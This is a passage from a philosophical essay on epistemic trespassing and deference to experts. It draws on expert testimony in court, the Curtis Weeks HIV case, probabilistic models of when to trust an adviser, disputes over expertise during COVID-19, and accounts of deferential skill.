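Gerken's other example is a psychologist who studies colour vision and appears in court as an expert witness. During cross-examination she comments on the significance of the defendant's troubled social environment, which is outside her specialism. Satta argues that no disclaimer would make this acceptable. His No Courtroom Trespassing Principle says that expert witnesses should not make any claim outside their expertise if normally only a qualified expert could make it in court.

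American federal law already forbids expert testimony from witnesses without relevant expertise, though they may describe what they saw or heard. If a psychologist begins a claim outside her field with "I'm not an expert on this, but", the opposing lawyer should object before she finishes. A witness who realizes she has strayed outside her field should still say so, but only to correct the mistake.

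Satta rejects qualifications partly because jurors may forget them. After hours of testimony, jurors can more easily remember that the psychologist was an expert witness than that she disclaimed expertise on one point. If each of twelve jurors independently has a 90% chance of remembering the disclaimer, the chance that they all do is about 28%. But jurors deliberate together, and one who remembers can remind the others, so this reason is not decisive.

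His other reason is stronger. Expert witnesses may testify only within their expertise, so if the judge lets the psychologist continue, jurors who know this rule have evidence that she is an expert on the point. Her disclaimer cannot fully cancel that evidence. A television station has no such rule, so the same disclaimer can work for the meteorologist.

Satta also gives moral reasons for the principle. Someone can lose his freedom in a trial, jurors need sound evidence to do their duty, and testifying as an expert is a privilege that a trespasser abuses. DiPaolo's account therefore fits the courtroom especially well. The court adds its own authority to the witness's, and jurors cannot ask anyone else.

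Satta's main example shows how much can depend on such testimony. In 1988 Curtis Weeks, a Texas prisoner with HIV, tried to escape during a transfer between prisons. He said he would take somebody with him and spat twice in a guard's face. A jury convicted him of attempted murder, which in Texas requires an act that could have caused death. Saliva does not transmit HIV, but three of the four witnesses the court accepted as "experts on HIV" told the jury that it might. Satta ranks the witnesses on Elizabeth Anderson's eight-level scale, which runs from laypeople (level 1) to leaders of the field (level 8).

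| Witness | Called by | Testimony about saliva | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor specialising in infectious diseases | Prosecution | The chance of transmission was "low but certainly not zero". | 5 |
| A psychologist with no medical training | Prosecution | Most experts agreed that there had been about ten cases. | 3 |
| An orthopaedic surgeon who had read about AIDS on her own | Prosecution | There were documented cases. | 3 |
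| A professor of medicine and microbiology who directed HIV research | Defence | Nobody had ever shown that it happened, and the virus in saliva is inactive. | 6 or higher |

An appeal court upheld the conviction because the jury had chosen to believe the witnesses who said that saliva could transmit the virus. Satta thinks the judge should have excluded the psychologist and the surgeon. Excluding them might not have prevented Weeks's conviction, because the infectious diseases doctor, whom Satta would have allowed to testify, also said transmission was possible. A rule against trespassing excludes the least qualified witnesses, but the jury may still rely on a qualified witness who is wrong.

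### Whether judges and jurors can tell

Satta argues that judges, lawyers and jurors can often recognise a trespasser from credentials and track record. They only have to see that orthopaedic surgery is a different specialism from infectious diseases, without working out whether saliva transmits HIV or even which witness to believe. This is easier at a trial than in everyday life, because the judge can demand evidence of a witness's qualifications and lawyers can question her about them under oath. The worst trespassers are usually the easiest to spot. Trespassing is harder to recognise between neighbouring fields, as when the physicist William Happer speaks about the climate.

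De Benedetto and Peruzzi (2026) argue that the main goal of cross-examination is to defeat a witness's testimony with higher-order evidence. The surgeon's admission that she had no formal training in infectious diseases is evidence of this kind. It gives jurors a reason to doubt her without showing that she was wrong about saliva.

Satta thinks jurors can also draw an inference from a side's choice of witness. Lawyers prefer real experts on the subject, so a side that calls a surgeon to testify about HIV may have found no specialist willing to say the same thing. The inference is weaker when a defendant cannot afford a specialist. Satta warns that if courts set the standard for witnesses too high, they could make it too hard for people to get expert help. Witnesses should be as rigorous as an ordinary expert in the field, but they need not be among its best.

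The jurors in Weeks's trial heard about the witnesses' backgrounds and convicted him anyway. Satta takes the case to show that the information was available, but it also shows that people may not use it. His own argument suggests that if permission to testify is evidence of expertise, a judge who accepts a surgeon as an expert on HIV gives jurors a reason to overlook her training.

Jurors may also care more about politics than credentials. *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople's judgments of expertise* (Güngör, Ballantyne and Celniker, 2026) is discouraging for any trial about a politically divisive subject. It is safer for judges to exclude trespassers than to rely on jurors to discount them, although in this case the judge failed too.

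### When the speaker's belief is sound

An expert can wrong her listeners even if she has good reason for what she believes. Suppose the engineer asks a reliable climatologist how long a drop in wind can last, and believes the answer. She has not trespassed in believing it, because she has not relied on her own judgement about the wind. Satta likewise assumes that accepting another person's testimony is not judging the matter oneself. The complaint from higher-order evidence therefore no longer applies to the engineer.

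She then gives the figure to a television audience as if she had worked it out herself. It is no less accurate, but viewers cannot tell that it comes from outside her field, or whom to ask if another engineer gives a different one. She has been careless with their trust in the way DiPaolo describes, though she has done less harm than Pauling, whose audience also got a wrong answer. The best remedy is to name the climatologist, because if she said only that she was no expert on wind, viewers might give a sound figure too little weight.

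In court, the engineer could not satisfy Satta's principle just by naming her source. A claim about the wind still needs an expert on wind, and she could not answer a lawyer's questions about how climatologists reached the figure. She could testify that a certain amount of storage will be enough if the figure is right, because that is a claim about the grid. She could testify about the wind itself only if she had learned enough climatology for the court to accept her as an expert on it. The federal rules allow this, since they recognise expertise from knowledge or experience as well as from formal training.

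## When an outsider may judge instead of deferring

The engineer defers to a climatologist for her wind figures, but she has worked with wind farms' output records for years and knows enough statistics to follow a paper on extreme weather. If the climatologist's figure looks wrong to her, she has to decide whether to believe it anyway. Ballantyne would expect her to have some special reason for trusting her own judgement, while Watson would presume in her favour because she works in a neighbouring field. Neither gives a figure for how reliable she would have to be.

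### How reliable an outsider has to be

Duijf (2021), in *Should one trust experts?*, compares the chance that a listener would choose correctly alone with the chance that an expert's advice would be right for her. The model covers choices between two options, one of which serves her interests better. The value of the advice depends on the expert's competence and on whether his interests align with hers. If they do, his advice suits her whenever he is right about the facts, but an expert who wants the opposite outcome will recommend the better option for her only when he gets the facts wrong.

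Let *a* be the probability that their interests align, and *c* the probability that the expert is right. Then:

chance that the advice suits the listener = *a* × *c* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *c*)

Suppose the engineer must choose between two storage plans. The climatologist advising her is right 90% of the time, and their interests align 80% of the time. His advice suits her with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, which is 0.74. She should defer unless she would choose correctly more than 74% of the time without him.

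An expert's interests can conflict with those of the person relying on them, even when the expert is honest. In one of Duijf's examples, a political expert recommends a party without knowing what the voter cares about. In another, a scientist concerned with public health and a parent concerned with one child may want different amounts of evidence before calling a vaccine safe. Likewise, the climatologist might want to prevent blackouts at any price, while the engineer has to stay within a budget.

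On this model, expertise cannot make up for misaligned interests. Even a climatologist who was never wrong would give the engineer suitable advice only 80% of the time. If their interests aligned only 40% of the time, an expert who was right 60% of the time would give suitable advice 48% of the time, while one who was right 90% of the time would do so only 42% of the time. But Duijf calculates that a layperson who is right 60% of the time should still defer to an expert who is right 80% of the time if their interests align at least 67% of the time.

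An outsider has much less scope to judge for herself when the question is purely factual and both she and the expert want only the truth. Because they share that aim, the advice is as reliable as the expert. To do better than the climatologist on how long a lull in the wind can last, the engineer would have to be right more than 90% of the time about a subject she has never studied.

### Misjudging one's own reliability

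The engineer has to estimate her own reliability to apply the threshold. Suppose she would choose the right storage plan 65% of the time but thinks she would do so 80% of the time. She ought to defer, because 65% is below the 74% threshold. But she thinks she is above it, so she relies on her own judgment and makes about 35 mistakes in every 100 such choices, rather than the 26 she would have made by deferring.

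Her mistake also makes her too suspicious of experts. Given her real reliability, she should defer to an expert who is right 90% of the time if the expert's interests align with hers in at least 69% of cases. Because she overrates herself, she will require about 88%, and will dismiss some advisers as biased when she should believe them.

Outsiders with relevant skills can easily make this mistake. Ballantyne and Dunning point out that skills transfer well only when a person is familiar with the new field, and an outsider may not notice how much familiarity she lacks. Her experience of experts may also mislead her. Duijf focuses on cases of regret, in which the listener would have been right and the expert was wrong. If the engineer's mistakes are independent of the expert's, she will have about 17 such cases in every 100 choices. She will also have about 26 in which the expert saved her from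 an error, but she may remember these less well. Someone who could only guess between the two plans would have 13 regrets. So a partly informed outsider will regret deferring more often than a complete novice, although both should defer.

The outsider may also misjudge why an expert's advice was bad. An expert who fully shares her interests but is right only 60% of the time gives her suitable advice in 60% of cases, and so does an infallible expert whose interests align with hers 60% of the time. Duijf shows that she cannot use their records of good and bad advice to tell them apart. If she mistakes a difference in priorities for incompetence, she may reject the infallible expert's facts along with his recommendations, when she could have accepted the facts and made the choice herself.

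Undue modesty also causes mistakes. An outsider who would be right 80% of the time but thinks the figure is 70% will defer to an expert who is right 74% of the time, and will make six more mistakes in every 100 choices than if she had judged for herself. The engineer could better estimate her own accuracy by writing down her answer before she consults anyone and checking it against what happens. That would work for next winter's wind, but not for a storm that comes once in a century.

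### Replacing one's reasons or weighing them

The engineer can use the threshold to choose whose answer to accept, but not to decide how confident to be or what to do with the evidence she already has. Linda Zagzebski and Thomas Grundmann defend preemption, the view that an authority's belief replaces the layperson's own reasons. On the rival total evidence view, the layperson weighs the authority's belief together with everything else she knows.

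Jäger distinguishes moderate opponents of preemption from uncompromising ones. Moderates, who include Jäger and Katherine Dormandy, accept that replacing one's reasons can be appropriate, for example when a layperson has no idea about the answer and knows that the authority is highly reliable. Jennifer Lackey, an uncompromising opponent, thinks it never is. The dispute makes little difference to someone with no relevant evidence, since she has nothing to replace, but it matters more to the engineer.

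Suppose again that the climatologist's advice is right 74% of the time and her own judgement 65% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. If she replaces her reasons with his advice, she will be 74% confident in it whatever she thought beforehand. If she weighs both, she will be about 84% confident in his advice when they agree and about 61% when they disagree. She should choose his plan in every case, so the difference between the two views matters only if she can look further before choosing. She might pay for another study if she is 61% confident and decide against it if she is 84% confident.

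Dormandy defends the general point with probability theory. According to Jäger, she argues that an authority's belief and a layperson's own reason together support a conclusion better than the belief alone, provided that the two are consistent and logically independent, and that neither makes the other less likely.

Defenders of preemption reply that an authority has often already considered the layperson's reasons. Suppose the climatologist has studied the wind farm records that the engineer relies on, and is 86% sure of his answer partly because of them. If she raises his 86% to 90% because of the records, she has counted them twice. If her reasoning were sound, the climatologist could also become more confident just by learning that an engineer had read the same records.

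Jäger is not convinced that this rules out weighing. Besides what is in the records, the engineer has learned that an authority believes the conclusion partly because of them. This does give her reason to think that she read the records correctly, but it is a much weaker reason to become surer of the conclusion than the climatologist is.

The double-counting reply fails when the authority has not seen the outsider's evidence. Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Józef Bocheński's time as a trainee pilot. Bocheński had worked out that he should fly a long route at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense, told him to fly a different way at 5,500 feet, and took off without explaining why. Bocheński eventually followed him. Bocheński seems to have had good reasons that the instructor had never heard. He could reasonably have obeyed while remaining less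 certain than the instructor that the lower route was better.

Sometimes an outsider has good enough evidence to settle the matter. In an example that Jäger takes from Constantin and Grundmann, an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible without a telescope, but a layperson looks up on a clear night and cannot see it.

Constantin and Grundmann accept that the layperson may then rely on her own eyes. On their account, the question has left the astronomer's domain because her method of answering it is now at least as good as his. Jäger objects that the astronomer would then also lose his authority on the question if she looked up and did see the comet, even though she would have confirmed his prediction.

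According to Jäger, Grundmann also lets laypeople reject an authority's claim if other authorities disagree, if it involves a logical mistake, or if it implies something false in another discipline. The last condition is especially useful to experts in other fields. If the climatologist's figures implied that a wind farm had produced more electricity than its turbines can generate, the engineer could reject them based on her own expertise.

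Most evidence is less decisive. Her records might show six still days at one site, which could mean a long regional lull or just a sheltered valley. Ideally she would believe what the climatologist would believe if he also had them, but she would have trouble guessing what that is. She would do better to send him the records and defer to his revised answer.

### Deferring in part

Preemption is hardest to defend when the outsider isn't sure that the other person is the better judge. A weighted principle of deference allows for this doubt:

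new confidence = (chance that the expert is the better judge × the expert's confidence) + (chance that he is not × one's own earlier confidence)

Suppose the engineer is 30% confident that a storage plan will be enough, and the climatologist is 90% confident.

| Chance, in her view, that he is the better judge | Her new confidence in the plan |
|---|---|
| 100% | 90% |
| 95% | 87% |
| 70% | 72% |
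| 50% | 60% |

An outsider's own opinion loses all influence, as it does under preemption, only if she is completely certain that the expert's judgment is better than hers. People should rarely be that certain, so her opinion nearly always keeps some influence, as the total evidence view requires. If the expert is well qualified, that influence is small, and she will end up believing almost exactly what he does.

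The principle does not protect her against overconfidence. If she ought to be 95% sure that he is the better judge but considers them equals, she will end up at 60% when she should be at 87%. The principle also assumes that she has no evidence he lacks. An average always falls between the two opinions, so if both are 74% confident, it stays at 74%. But if they started from even odds and each reached 74% from independent evidence, the combined evidence would support about 89%.

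### Knowing how and to whom to defer

An outsider may have good evidence, sound skills and a fair idea of her own reliability, and still go wrong. Levy and Varley think that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but that trespassing is justified only if the trespasser also has a refined sense of how, and to whom, she ought to defer.

Levy and Varley use "deference" to mean taking a field's opinions and the shape of its debates very seriously when deliberating, and being suitably cautious about dissenting. This is weaker than believing what someone says. They call the sense of how to defer in this way the guardrails. It is largely know-how that people acquire through long experience in a field, so trespassers almost always lack it.

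A statistician might read a trial of a blood pressure drug and notice that the analysis left out patients who had stopped taking it. She has the evidence and the skill to assess it, and she is right about the flaw. She concludes that the drug doesn't work. A researcher who had spent years on such drugs might know that three later trials had avoided the flaw and found the same benefit, or that the field had already debated her objection at length and resolved it. The statistician could find the later trials by searching, but she would find it harder to learn which objections specialists still worry about and which critics they have good reason to ignore.

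The guardrails also matter because nobody is equally reliable on every question. Suppose the statistician is right 90% of the time about whether an analysis is sound, but only 55% of the time about whether a treatment works. If she doesn't notice that she has moved from the first question to the second, she will compare 90% with the threshold when she should compare 55%. Someone with experience of the field would see that the flaw in one trial is only weak evidence about whether the drug works.

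This diagnosis and its remedy both differ from Ballantyne's. An outsider who lacks evidence can read more, but on Levy and Varley's account reading will seldom supply the know-how, so she could instead work with someone who has it. A cardiologist could quickly tell the statistician that everyone in the field knows about the flaw. To find a cardiologist, the statistician only needs to be able to identify a relevant authority, which is the competence that Kallestrup and Cavasin associate with apt deferral. But she would need some of the know-how she lacks to judge whether that cardiologist's opinion is typical of the field.

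Long experience can also teach people to share their field's mistakes. *Friend or Foe?* argues that some significant discoveries would have been impossible without trespassers. An outsider who took the shape of an unsound field's debates very seriously might never ask the question that would expose its flaws. Levy and Varley ask for caution in dissent, so they need not condemn every outsider who challenges a field. But caution can feel the same to an outsider whether the field is sound or unsound, so she needs other evidence, such as failed predictions, to tell which it is.

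### When the science is not settled

In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, no field had long experience of the disease. Levy and Savulescu (2020), in *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic*, argue that experts in other subjects were then obliged to question the policy response, although it would be irresponsible for them to question the safety of vaccines in the same way. This is a hard test for any rule about outsiders, particularly as Neil Levy is so strict about trespassing elsewhere. The argument runs roughly as follows:

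1. Outsiders should defer to a scientific consensus when it is reliable.
2. A consensus becomes reliable when many people with different kinds of expertise have tested it over time.
3. By May 2020, no consensus about how to respond to the pandemic had gone through such testing.
4. The right response depended on economics, mental health, ethics and other subjects as well as epidemiology.
5. So experts in those subjects should have helped to test the proposed responses rather than deferring.

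Levy and Savulescu say that climate science also once needed scrutiny from outsiders. Lawyers, economists and philosophers helped build today's broad agreement that the world must cut its carbon dioxide emissions dramatically. They think the time for outsiders to second-guess climate science has long passed.

They do not invite outsiders to decide which epidemiologists are right. People tend to greatly overestimate how well they understand complicated mechanisms, and even experts in other sciences usually have only a general grasp of epidemiology. Outsiders also cannot safely split the difference. If one doctor recommends a course of antibiotics and another recommends none, both may agree that half a dose would be the worst choice.

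Looking for the more credible expert doesn't help much when both sides are eminent. Neil Ferguson, whose modelling influenced the British government's response to COVID-19, led a centre for infectious disease analysis at Imperial College London. John Ioannidis, who urged a less heavy-handed response, was one of the most cited medical researchers in the world. Levy and Savulescu conclude that the least bad option for governments was to rely on their established expert advisers. Academics in other fields did not have to make the decision, so they were freer to challenge it.

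Some of the judgments that outsiders could challenge were about values. The models that guided British policy counted every life equally, whereas many ethicists prefer to count years of life. Suppose one policy would save 1,000 people who would each live another five years, and another would save 200 people who would each live another forty. The first saves more lives, but the second saves more years of life (8,000 rather than 5,000). Epidemiologists can estimate these totals, but they aren't trained to judge which matters more. In terms of Duijf's model, an outsider could trust the epidemiologists' competence and still doubt that their recommendation served her values.

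An ethicist who raises this point is not trespassing, because the question belongs to her field. Levy later wrote that someone who can assess claims about the evolution of viruses will typically be unable to judge whether the benefits of lockdowns outweigh the costs. The two positions are consistent, because there may be authorities on each part of a question even if nobody is an authority on the whole. The ethicist should still defer to virologists about how the virus spreads.

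But Levy and Savulescu question more than values. They call the assumptions behind one forecast of 40 million deaths questionable, and say that plausible alternatives about the fatality rate and the effects of physical barriers would reverse the advice. They also hold that mathematical modelling is not exclusive to epidemiologists. Other modellers can certainly check whether a model's results follow from its assumptions. But whether a fatality rate is plausible is a question about the disease, and Levy and Savulescu say they have no expertise in epidemiology. Their case is stronger when they cite surveys in which epidemiologists' predictions differed dramatically, because an outsider can report a disagreement without taking a side.

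An outsider must also judge whether the science is settled. Climate change deniers, for example, say that climate science is not. Levy and Savulescu look for peer review, replication, and testing by separate groups with different methods, all of which take time. In May 2020 the virus had been known for only a few months, so anyone could see that there had not been enough time. It is harder to tell when there has been enough testing. Someone who was right to question the experts at the start could keep raising the same objections after researchers had answered them, and without the guardrails she might not notice the answers.

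## Which errors are failures of deferential skill

Someone who keeps repeating objections that epidemiologists have already answered is making a mistake, which could have several causes. She may not know how to find out what epidemiologists now think, or she may know how but be too angry to bother. Or she may have asked an epidemiologist who gave her a careless reply. Each cause needs a different remedy, and Kallestrup and Cavasin's account of deferral offers a way to tell them apart.

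### Tracing a failure to its source

On their account, the success of a deferral depends on the deferrer's skill, shape and situation, and on the competence of the person she asks. If conditions are normal, we can set her surroundings aside. One of these explanations must then be true:

- She lacks the skill.
- She has the skill but did not use it, or used it in bad shape.
- The deferee let her down.

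Kallestrup and Cavasin explain what makes a deferral succeed but say much less about why one fails, and they do not use their account to decide which errors are failures of skill. They also do not mention trespassing, so treating it as a failure of skill extends their account.

Normal conditions can include an occasional impostor. If a patient meets the only fake doctor in an honest town, it makes sense to blame the fake doctor and not the town. A real authority can also let her down, through bias or an honest mistake.

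One failure is therefore weak evidence about a person's skill. Suppose 95% of a town's recognised experts are authorities, and each authority is right 90% of the time. Someone who always picks a recognised expert will still fail about 15% of the time. Suppose one person in ten lacks the skill, and that such people fail 60% of the time. The chance that a person lacks the skill is then only about 31% after one failed deferral, but about 66% after two independent failures.

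When someone forms a false belief by deferring to a doctor, it helps to ask what a skilled, unimpaired person would have done in her situation. If that person would have consulted the same doctor and formed the same belief, her skill was not at fault.

### Two ways to choose the wrong adviser

Colin has high blood pressure and wants to know whether he can take ibuprofen. His town has honest, well-trained pharmacists, but he thinks that anyone in a white tunic at the chemist's is a pharmacist, so he asks the assistant who sells make-up. She tells him that ibuprofen is fine, because she takes it herself. Colin is sober and in no hurry, and he would ask her about a different drug next week and send his mother to her too, so his mistake comes from a lack of deferential skill.

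Ruth knows who the pharmacist is. But she has booked a walking holiday and her knee hurts, so she believes her walking guide, who says everyone takes ibuprofen. If her sister had asked about the same tablets, Ruth would have sent her to the pharmacist. Ruth has deferential skill, but wishful thinking has kept her from using it properly.

Wishful thinking could have caused Ruth's mistake in two ways. She may never have asked the pharmacist, in which case she left her skill unused and a reminder might have been enough. Or she may have asked, heard the warning, and told herself that pharmacists are always too cautious. In that case she was judging her advisers when she was in no state to judge them well, and she would have done better to let her sister decide whom to believe. A lesson in reading credentials, which would help Colin, would not help Ruth in either case.

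If Ruth does this about everything she cares about, it is harder to tell whether the fault lies in her skill or her shape, because a lifelong habit of wishful thinking is as stable as a skill. But if she still chooses good advisers for her sister, she must have kept the skill.

### Three meanings of trespassing

People could use the word "trespassing" for any of these:

- An expert judges a question in another field for herself when she should defer, as Pauling did about vitamin C.
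- A layperson follows an authority outside that authority's field, as people did when they took vitamin C on Pauling's word.
- A layperson ranks two experts by forming her own view of the matter they disagree about.

Under Ballantyne's definition, people trespass only by judging for themselves. People who believed Pauling relied on a trespasser but did not trespass themselves. Levy compares ranking experts in this way to trespassing but accepts that a layperson who does it is not literally a trespasser.

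A chemist who believes what an oncologist tells her about cancer is doing none of these things, though it can sound like trespassing if we define the word loosely. *Trespassing Testimony in Scientific Collaboration* introduces the term to cover a person's judgements about a domain in which they are not an expert. Read literally, that definition might include every patient who believes her doctor.

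Ballantyne's definition does not have this result, because he allows novices to accept a field's answers from its experts. A trespasser tries to answer as the experts do, but without their evidence or skills. Levy makes the contrast explicit by saying that a trespasser "adjudicates", or reaches a conclusion by personally assessing the evidence rather than accepting testimony. He prefers this to defining trespassing as merely crossing a boundary, because scientists often question a neighbouring field's conclusions without doing harm.

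So deferring outside one's own field is not trespassing, and it is usually right. A chemist who refused to believe anything outside chemistry would have to give up most of what she knows. She should not defer if the other field is unsound, or if its experts disagree and she has no good way to choose between them. If she asks the wrong person, she makes the same kind of mistake as Colin or Ruth.

### Matching questions to fields

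Whether vitamin C cures colds is a question for medical researchers. Pauling and his followers all needed to recognise this to know that they should not rely on his judgement. They needed the same ability, which is to match a question to the field that can answer it.

The competence at identifying a relevant deferee that Kallestrup and Cavasin describe must include this ability, because a relevant deferee is an authority on the subject of the question. In their example, someone who wants to know about a rule in the UK Highway Code looks for a traffic police officer or, if necessary, a road traffic lawyer. She might ask the officer what the rule forbids, and the lawyer whether breaking it would make her liable for a crash. She could recognise the credentials of both and still take her question to the wrong one.

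Ranking experts by one's own view of the question is a different mistake from consulting the wrong field. A patient whose two doctors disagree about ibuprofen has already chosen the right field, medicine. She makes this mistake if she sides with the doctor whose account of the kidneys seems more plausible to her.

Some evidence suggests that people are good at matching questions to experts. *We May Not Need an Electorate of Scientists* (2016), from the American public radio station WAMC, reports a study by Rainer Bromme and Eva Thomm at the University of Münster. They asked 98 undergraduates how relevant experts from various disciplines were to particular science topics. The students did quite well without special knowledge of the topics, and other research suggests that even primary school children are fairly good at this. But the students were judging topics on paper, and matching is probably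 harder when a famous scientist is answering the question on television, or when one already has an opinion about it.

Watson (2022), in *Epistemic neighbors*, argues that novices need to recognise when an expert is "properly in their lane". Sometimes this is easy. *Pseudoexpertise* mentions sociologists who support intelligent design, the view that a designer shaped living things, and most people can see that this view is not about society. It is much harder to tell whether a physicist talking about the climate is in their lane.

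Sometimes the right person to ask is a generalist. Watson describes a family doctor who tells his patients there is no evidence that vaccines cause autism. Family doctors are not experts in virology, epidemiology or public health, but Watson thinks this doctor can reassure his patients without trespassing. On Kallestrup and Cavasin's definition, he can still be an authority for them. A patient who refused to believe anyone but a virologist would be matching her question to expertise too narrowly.

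Hybrid questions make matching difficult even in normal conditions. Ballantyne's example is what caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous period, which draws on palaeontology, geology, climatology, oceanography and other fields. He adds that a question can be hybrid even if experts from only one field are working on it. A layperson who checked who was studying such a question would find only that field and might reasonably stop looking.

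She also has more chances to go wrong. Suppose she has a 90% chance of finding an authority on each part of a question, and each authority is right 90% of the time. If the question belongs to a single field, she has an 81% chance of getting the right answer from an authority. If it has four independent parts, her chance of getting all four right answers this way is about 43%.

Even if a layperson gets every part of a question right, somebody has to put the parts together. Levy recalls that people argued during the pandemic about whether epidemiologists should take precedence over economists or political scientists in advising on policy, and he thinks a novice could not settle this. The difficulty would remain even if every expert in each of those fields were an authority. A skilled layperson could therefore find nobody with authority on the whole question, even in conditions that are normal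 as Kallestrup and Cavasin define them.

A layperson who cannot find an expert on lockdown policy as a whole has not shown a lack of skill if no such expert exists. She can still make a mistake by treating an epidemiologist's view of lockdowns as authoritative on their economic costs. A skilled deferrer would believe the epidemiologist about infections, ask an economist about jobs, and suspend judgement on the overall policy if nobody could combine their answers.

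The table applies the diagnosis to these cases, with the likely source of any fault in italics.

| Case | Skill | Shape | Situation | Deferee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colin asks the make-up assistant. | *Cannot recognise a pharmacist* | Good | Normal | Not an authority |
| Ruth believes her walking guide. | Present | *Wishful thinking* | Normal | Not an authority |
| A patient's doctor answers from bias. | Present and used | Good | Normal | *An authority who does not use his knowledge* |
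| A patient in Audrey's town asks an impostor. | Present and used | Good | *Most recognised experts are impostors* | Not an authority |
| A chemist judges a cancer treatment for herself. | *Missing, or present and unused* | Perhaps overconfident | Normal | Nobody consulted |
| A reader believes the chemist about cancer. | *Poor matching* | Good | Normal | *An authority on another subject* |
| A patient ranks two doctors by her own view of the kidneys. | *Good matching, but a poor way of choosing* | Good | Normal | Two recognised experts who disagree |
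| A voter relies on an epidemiologist about the whole lockdown policy. | *Does not divide the question* | Good | Normal within each field, but perhaps nobody to ask about the whole | An authority on part of the question |
| A chemist believes an oncologist about cancer. | Present and used | Good | Normal | An authority, so nothing has gone wrong |

### Trespassers who know better

In the preface to his 1944 book on biology, which Ballantyne quotes, the physicist Erwin Schrödinger observes that people usually expect a scientist not to write on any topic "of which he is not a master". He then explains why he is breaking this rule, so he clearly knew which field his subject belonged to. Other experts may also know that a question belongs to another field but give way under pressure. Ballantyne thinks that academics in the public eye may find it almost impossible not to trespass once journalists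 start asking them questions.

These cases count against treating all trespassing as a lack of skill. A scientist flustered by the cameras is in bad shape, much as Ruth is, but Schrödinger made a considered decision. Sosa separates the theory of knowledge from what he calls intellectual ethics, which concerns what to inquire into and how. The choice between working something out and asking someone else seems to belong to intellectual ethics.

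Working out an answer oneself instead of deferring can also be a good choice. Kallestrup and Cavasin repeat Sosa's comparison with a crossword, where being told the answers would defeat the purpose. A chemist may likewise study cancer because she wants to understand it. She trespasses only if she becomes confident of her own answers too soon.

A more basic difficulty is that someone who never tries to defer cannot fail at deferring, just as an archer who does not shoot cannot miss. But in Sosa's theory, competence also plays a role in deciding when to hold back. A trespasser who does not realise that a question lies outside her field has matched the question to the wrong field, and so makes a judgement she should have left to others. That can fairly be called a failure of deferential skill. If she does realise it and carries on, the fault lies in her shape or her choices.

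Her behaviour elsewhere may show which it is. A physicist who pronounces on cancer in public but consults an oncologist about his own symptoms can match questions to fields. Levy and Varley would add that someone who finds the right field may still lack the know-how to defer well within it.

### The wrong done to listeners

DiPaolo objects to trespassing because it abuses an expert's authority over people who cannot easily check what he says. Deferential skill concerns how a person forms her own beliefs, so a lack of it cannot explain why this abuse is wrong.

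Either fault can occur without the other. Watson imagines an uncle, perhaps an engineer, who lectures his family about politics. He may be bad at seeing where his competence ends, but his relatives know him well and he isn't using his profession to persuade them, so he does little harm. By contrast, a doctor might know exactly where her expertise ends and still wrong her patients by using her title to sell a supplement she knows nothing about.

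The skill account should therefore leave the explanation of this wrong to DiPaolo. It can still help explain the listeners' mistake, because experts can make it easier or harder for listeners to match their questions to the right expert. Watson, a clinical ethicist at two hospitals, says he has to distinguish his recommendations carefully from medical and legal advice. A listener who hears such a distinction and ignores it has matched her question to the wrong expert. If the expert never draws the distinction, he shares the blame for her error.

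### Trespassers who are right

Outsiders sometimes succeed where experts have failed. Watson describes a problem that NASA had failed to solve for thirty years. NASA posted it online, and a retired telecommunications engineer sent in the solution within six months. Watson also cites studies in which team-based care reduced medical errors by around 20%, and a forecasting project in which teams were 23% more accurate than individuals. The forecasting teams did better only when their members had different kinds of expertise and were free to raise any concern. Given how much outsiders can contribute, it may seem unreasonable to count their judgements as failures.

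A correct answer does not show that someone was right to judge for herself, since she may have guessed. But the NASA solution was probably not a guess. The engineer presumably had skills the problem required, in which case he did not need to defer. Members of a medical team usually have colleagues who can check their suggestions, so they are not relying on their own judgement alone.

These successes also show that matching a question to a field differs from matching it to a job title. In another of Watson's examples, a neurosurgeon corrects a palliative care trainee's calculation of a pain medication dose. The dose falls within the trainee's specialty, but the neurosurgeon has more experience with such calculations. If she deferred to the trainee because of his specialty, she would be matching the question to the wrong person.

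Levy allows for a harder case, in which corruption makes a field's own experts less reliable than outsiders. A defender of the skill account can legitimately reply that the diagnosis does not apply because conditions in a corrupt field are not normal. But this reply would be too convenient if she could use it whenever a trespasser turned out to be right.

### Whether "normal" makes the account impossible to refute

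If we called conditions normal only when skilled people succeeded in them, every failure by a skilled person would show that conditions were abnormal, and no evidence could count against the account.

Levy compares the average Fox News viewer with the average reader of the *New York Times*. Neither checks the credentials of the experts they encounter. Both respond to minimal cues, such as a caption giving the expert's position, and trust their news source to have chosen well. Levy considers both rational. If the viewer forms a false belief about the climate, we could easily say that he used the same skill as the reader in worse surroundings. That explains his error only if we have evidence, apart from the false belief itself, that his surroundings were worse.

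Kallestrup and Cavasin's definition avoids this circle because it depends on whether most recognised experts are authorities, not on whether any particular deferral succeeds. We could test the viewer's surroundings by sampling the experts who appear on the channel and checking how many have relevant training and represent the evidence accurately. We would have to do this before looking at what viewers believe.

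The same approach could produce evidence against the account. Suppose inspectors test a random sample of a town's doctors and estimate that 95% are authorities who answer correctly 90% of the time. Patients who choose a doctor by licence should then get a true answer from an authority about 86% of the time. If alert patients who did this succeeded only half the time, we could not easily blame the town or its doctors, because the inspectors checked both. We would have to conclude that recognising licences is not the skill patients need, or that the account is wrong.

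Hybrid questions show that the definition should also require someone who can answer the question at hand. The test depends on inspectors who can recognise an authority. They can do this in medicine by comparing doctors' advice with what happens to patients. But in morality, people who disagree about the answers will usually disagree about who the authorities are, so either side can attribute the other's success to abnormal conditions.
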